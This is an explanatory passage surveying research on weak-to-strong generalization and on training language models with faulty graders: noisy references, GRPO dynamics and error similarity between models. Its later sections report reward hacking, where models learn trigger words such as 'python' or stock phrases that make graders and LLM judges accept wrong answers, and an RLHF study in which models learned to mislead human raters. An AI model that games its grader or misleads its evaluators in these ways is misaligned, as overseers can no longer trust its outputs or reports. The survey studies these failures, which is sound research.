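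*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) makes the limits of these gains more precise by analyzing when a student's error can shrink at a faster *rate* than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. This depends on whether the supervisor's error comes mainly from variance (accidents of its particular training set) or from bias (a consistent failure to represent the correct answer). If variance dominates and the supervisor is poorly tuned, a student with suitable size and regularization can always achieve a faster rate. If bias dominates, the student can do so only in some settings. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student never can. So accidental errors, like the first birdwatcher's slips, are again easier to remove.

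*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) also describes this filtering. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. If the network can recognize distant birds, an engineer might do better with the first birdwatcher, who has a 10% error rate, than with the second, who has a 5% error rate.

Early stopping also appears in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), where the student learns the simpler components of its supervisor's function first. If training stops at the right point, the student has learned the components that belong to the true function, while those that contain mostly errors have barely changed. The structure-first reading relies on this order of learning, but the order helps only against errors that are more complicated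 than the true function.

According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories generally assume that the student has greater capacity, is regularized more strongly or differently, or stops training early. The paper starts with a student that has none of these advantages, a linear model of the same kind as its supervisor that trains to convergence, and examines how the number of examples the supervisor labels affects the student. Greater capacity would then be only one of several ways to get a better student.

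Most of this theory covers linear models or networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. It shows that a student can outperform its supervisor in several ways, but we can't tell from it which ones operated in the GPT-4 family.

### Models that err alike

If a student improves by bringing knowledge that its supervisor lacks, it should improve less when the two models already make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested this with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions, so simple agreement says little about whether they err alike. The researchers therefore compared the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

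$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and values near 1 mean they make nearly the same mistakes.

Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is much better at the task. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

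Students also learned things from their supervisors that the same model had not learned from correct labels. On examples that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So copying a supervisor can help as well as harm, and the model trained on correct labels doesn't set a true upper limit on the student's performance.

The same paper reports that models' mistakes are becoming more alike. It grouped 130 language models by accuracy on two collections of difficult questions and compared each model only with models from other developers. The more accurate groups had more similar errors, even after the adjustment for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

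This and the finding that larger students share fewer of their supervisors' errors can both be true, because Burns and colleagues compared large models with much smaller ones, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A strong model may make few of a weak model's mistakes but many of another strong model's. If so, developers who replace a weak grader with a strong one would get fewer wrong labels, but the student would be more likely to share the errors that remain.

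Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, a large judge, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% of the time, compared with 51%).

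## Training language models with rewards from a faulty grader

Goel and colleagues' judges only scored answers, so their mistakes did not affect the models they judged. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on such scores. It writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In mathematics and programming, the grader is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call training with such graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but these graders make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of common math checkers in four configurations. The checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

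### An error must appear before training can reinforce it

A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. Answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

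Suppose the reference answer to a question is wrong. If two of the model's eight attempts give that answer, each gets an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six, including any correct ones, get about −0.6. If no attempt gives it, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is also 0 and the question has no effect on training. In supervised learning, the wrong label would have entered the loss in both cases.

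In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 800 math problems after corrupting some of the reference answers. They replaced those answers with text the model was very unlikely to write in one version, and with wrong answers the model had produced during training in the other. The table gives the average score on six math benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

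| Wrong reference answers | Model is unlikely to write them | Model has written them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Wrong references that the model never matches do harm mainly by leaving fewer useful training problems. Even when 90% of the references were wrong in this way, training on the 80 remaining problems was enough to raise the score by 11 points. Wrong references that the model does match did more harm at every percentage, although the difference was small between 30% and 70%. At 90%, the model scored lower after training than before.

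Yang and colleagues also found that the model learned in an order similar to that of image classifiers. When half the references were wrong, the accuracy of the model's most common answer at first rose about as fast on mislabeled questions as on the others. Later in training, it lagged behind on the mislabeled questions. Yang and colleagues explain that the model uses the same weights for all questions, so learning from correctly labeled ones also helps with the others. Their theorem about this early phase assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong reference.

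They used the early phase to repair the data. When the model's most common answer to a question stayed the same and became more frequent, they made that answer the new reference. When 50% of the references were wrong in the more harmful way, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9.

### The dispute over wrong answers in mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues started a dispute about grader errors with *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported large gains from training on incorrect or random rewards. Zhu and Kang recount in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that a model trained only on incorrect reference answers came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems. Shao and colleagues suggested that training had drawn out reasoning patterns the model had already learned in pretraining.

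A random reward accepts each answer with a fixed probability, such as one half, regardless of its content. It carries no information about the question, so any gain must have another source. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards, combined with the usual limit on the size of each update, mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorized answers. If any of these explanations is right, the gain from random rewards is not evidence that the model either copied or resisted its grader's errors.

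Zhu and Kang disputed the result of training on incorrect answers. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model later trained on them. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 by hand, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and used a symbolic checker and a second model to compare them with the supposedly wrong ones. This removed 16.4% of the data. If only 16.4% of the answers had been correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so some correct answers may have remained.

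After training on wrong answers to the 12,769 remaining problems, the model's accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems than after training on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were.

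Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings are invalid, but the two sets of results differ less than that suggests. Training entirely on wrong answers caused a loss of up to 5% in one and 9% in the other. In both cases the model could still solve the problems after this training, probably because it still learned the right format from wrong answers that used it.

Random reference answers did much more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. A random number almost never matches the correct answer, so nearly every answer it accepts is wrong. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' result with random rewards, because a coin toss accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

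Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using a dataset called BIRD that pairs questions with database queries meant to answer them. They checked 600 examples and found that 372, or 62%, were wrong. They trained five large models on either the original or the corrected examples and tested them on a separately corrected test set. The models trained on the originals had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy.

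The human errors therefore made the models worse on new questions. The models may have copied the annotators' mistakes there, but Zhu and Kang measured only accuracy, which could also have fallen because the wrong references left fewer good examples to learn from.

### Rewards for the model's own mistakes

The model earned on average 149% more reward during training on wrong answers than during training on clean data. Zhu and Kang attribute this to the model having written the wrong answers itself, so it was already likely to give them again. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, this type of reward uses the model's most frequent answer as the reference, on questions where that answer was wrong.

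This experiment therefore does not meet a condition of Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the model initially favored the wrong answer over the correct one. Training strengthened that preference. The model's answers became less varied. Its first attempts were slightly better than the untrained model's, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems.

The high reward is evidence of copying in the weakest sense, matching wrong labels on the training questions. The model could match them without memorizing anything, because the errors were its own and it could predict them from the questions. In supervised learning, a network needs many examples to learn when its grader errs, but this model already made the grader's errors before training, and training only had to make them more frequent.

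This could matter when one language model writes or checks the reference answers for another. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so a strong student may already tend to make the same errors as a strong grader. Zhu and Kang's experiment is the extreme case, in which the two models are the same.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty grader only slows learning or changes where it ends. They describe the grader by two error rates. The false-positive rate $\delta_{FP}$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate $\delta_{FN}$ is the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \delta_{FN}$ and a wrong one earns $\delta_{FP}$. The difference is

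$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, which treats training as continuous, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows the process. With $J = 0.5$, Rad and colleagues estimate, training takes roughly twice as long. If $J$ is zero, the rewards push in no direction. If $J$ is below zero, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and wrong answers take over.

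They tested this by training a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs while flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
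| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The claim that noise doesn't affect the final result has weaker support, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas predict faster progress at that stage when there are no false negatives. The start of training explains the difference better. At $p = 0.87$, $\sigma(p)$ is larger for a grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers than for one that rejects 70% of correct answers, so the formula predicts that learning is less than half as fast with the first grader.

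When $J$ is positive, the model improves despite the grader's errors, so the experiment doesn't show copying in any sense. When $J$ is negative, the model learns to give certain answers because the grader wrongly rates them higher.

### Errors that depend on the question

In their experiments, Rad and colleagues decide independently for each answer whether the grader errs, using the same two error rates for every question. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in their theory in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and say that real deployments can violate it. Zhu and Kang object that real errors depend on the question, and that a grading program with a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time.

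The formula for $J$ shows how much this matters. If a question has a single correct answer and the reference is wrong, the grader rejects every correct response, so $\delta_{FN} = 1$ and

$$J = -\delta_{FP}.$$

On that question, $J$ can't be positive, however accurate the grader is overall. It is zero if the model never gives the reference's wrong answer and negative if it sometimes does. Yang and colleagues tested this distinction. A grader whose references are 90% correct has a high average $J$, but it still pushes the model toward a wrong answer on some of the other 10% of questions. Zhu and Kang's objection therefore holds for individual questions.

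The formula for one question doesn't show whether the damage spreads to other questions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. $J$ was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest, an average of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no rewards reversed. When they reversed the rewards on half of the questions, which made the average zero, the model did not learn.

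The average therefore predicted the direction here, even though the errors depended on the question. The most likely reason, as with the 100 ravens, is that correct solutions to different problems share methods, while wrong answers have less in common. But the average isn't a safe guide, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, an average $J$ of 0.4.

Cai and colleagues found another case in which training failed even though $J$ was positive. Their grader wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers in every format. It wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six math benchmarks before training and 17.6% afterwards. By Rad and colleagues' account, the model should have improved in both groups of formats.

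Two methods of correcting for the grader's error rates raised the average to 31.2% and 31.9%, so the scores evidently contained enough information to learn from. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual reward normalization, which may account for part of the difference. Either way, a positive $J$ did not guarantee that ordinary training would improve the model.

### Answers that win mistaken approval

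A grader's mistakes are more dangerous when one feature of an answer can earn approval on many questions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported an early case with human raters. After training on human feedback, models that answered questions and wrote programs became better at convincing people they were right, but their answers were no more correct.

To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models on a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing because training had not rewarded good ones, and many raters said they were unsure. This supports the paper's conclusion that the original reward had taught the models to exploit the raters' weaknesses. Such exploitation is a clear case of copying,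 in the sense that the models produce outputs because the grader mistakenly approves them.

More recent studies have found the same behavior with automated graders, sometimes in a much more extreme form. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarize, a grader for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% when the grader made no errors. When the grader instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When a trigger like these worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

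Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger added. This fits the prediction that predictable errors do the most harm, with the added condition that the model must already produce the trigger sometimes. It also shows why an error rate measured before training can mislead. If few wrong answers contain "python", the false-positive rate starts low and $J$ starts close to 1. As training makes the word more common, the false-positive rate rises, even though the grader hasn't changed.

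Language models used as judges have such triggers even though nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi report that when single symbols and stock opening phrases were submitted in place of an answer, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. In one training run with a susceptible judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, and most of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

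A judge may also become less reliable as the models it grades improve. One judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Larger models might therefore have more wrong answers approved even if they make fewer mistakes. That comparison used fixed sets of answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured the effect during reinforcement learning.

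### Weak tests that did little harm

A persistent flaw in a grader doesn't always change what a model learns. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a set of programming exercises with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests every time. Using GRPO, Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model on the original tests and another on a replacement set with about a hundred tests per exercise, repeating the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang fixed the analysis plan in advance.

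The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests confirmed bugs in about 48%, which means many of these rewards went to incorrect code. Yet the two copies of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new exercises, and in Zhang's analysis the difference was probably at most 0.75 points.

The model did not become more likely to write such programs. Their share of the rewards was about the same at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. So there is no sign here that the grader's mistaken approval changed the model's behavior, even though the grader was wrong in the same way every time. In the largest group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different, and none looked like a deliberate trick. A bug that passes one exercise's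 tests usually won't help with another, whereas the word "python" worked on any problem.

The model had only 1.5 billion weights and trained for 400 steps. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn a flaw that the weak tests share, such as never checking empty inputs. Zhang makes no claim about either case.

An engineer who sees only the rewards might not notice such a change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, assuming the grader doesn't change during training. It also shows that the information available in training is in general not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem with their student models, because they couldn't tell from the supervisor's labels when to stop training.

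Moya and colleagues propose checking a sample of answers independently and using the results to correct the rewards. At any point in training, this makes wrongly accepted answers less likely and correct ones more likely, if the correction outweighs the grader's push toward errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, checking only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.
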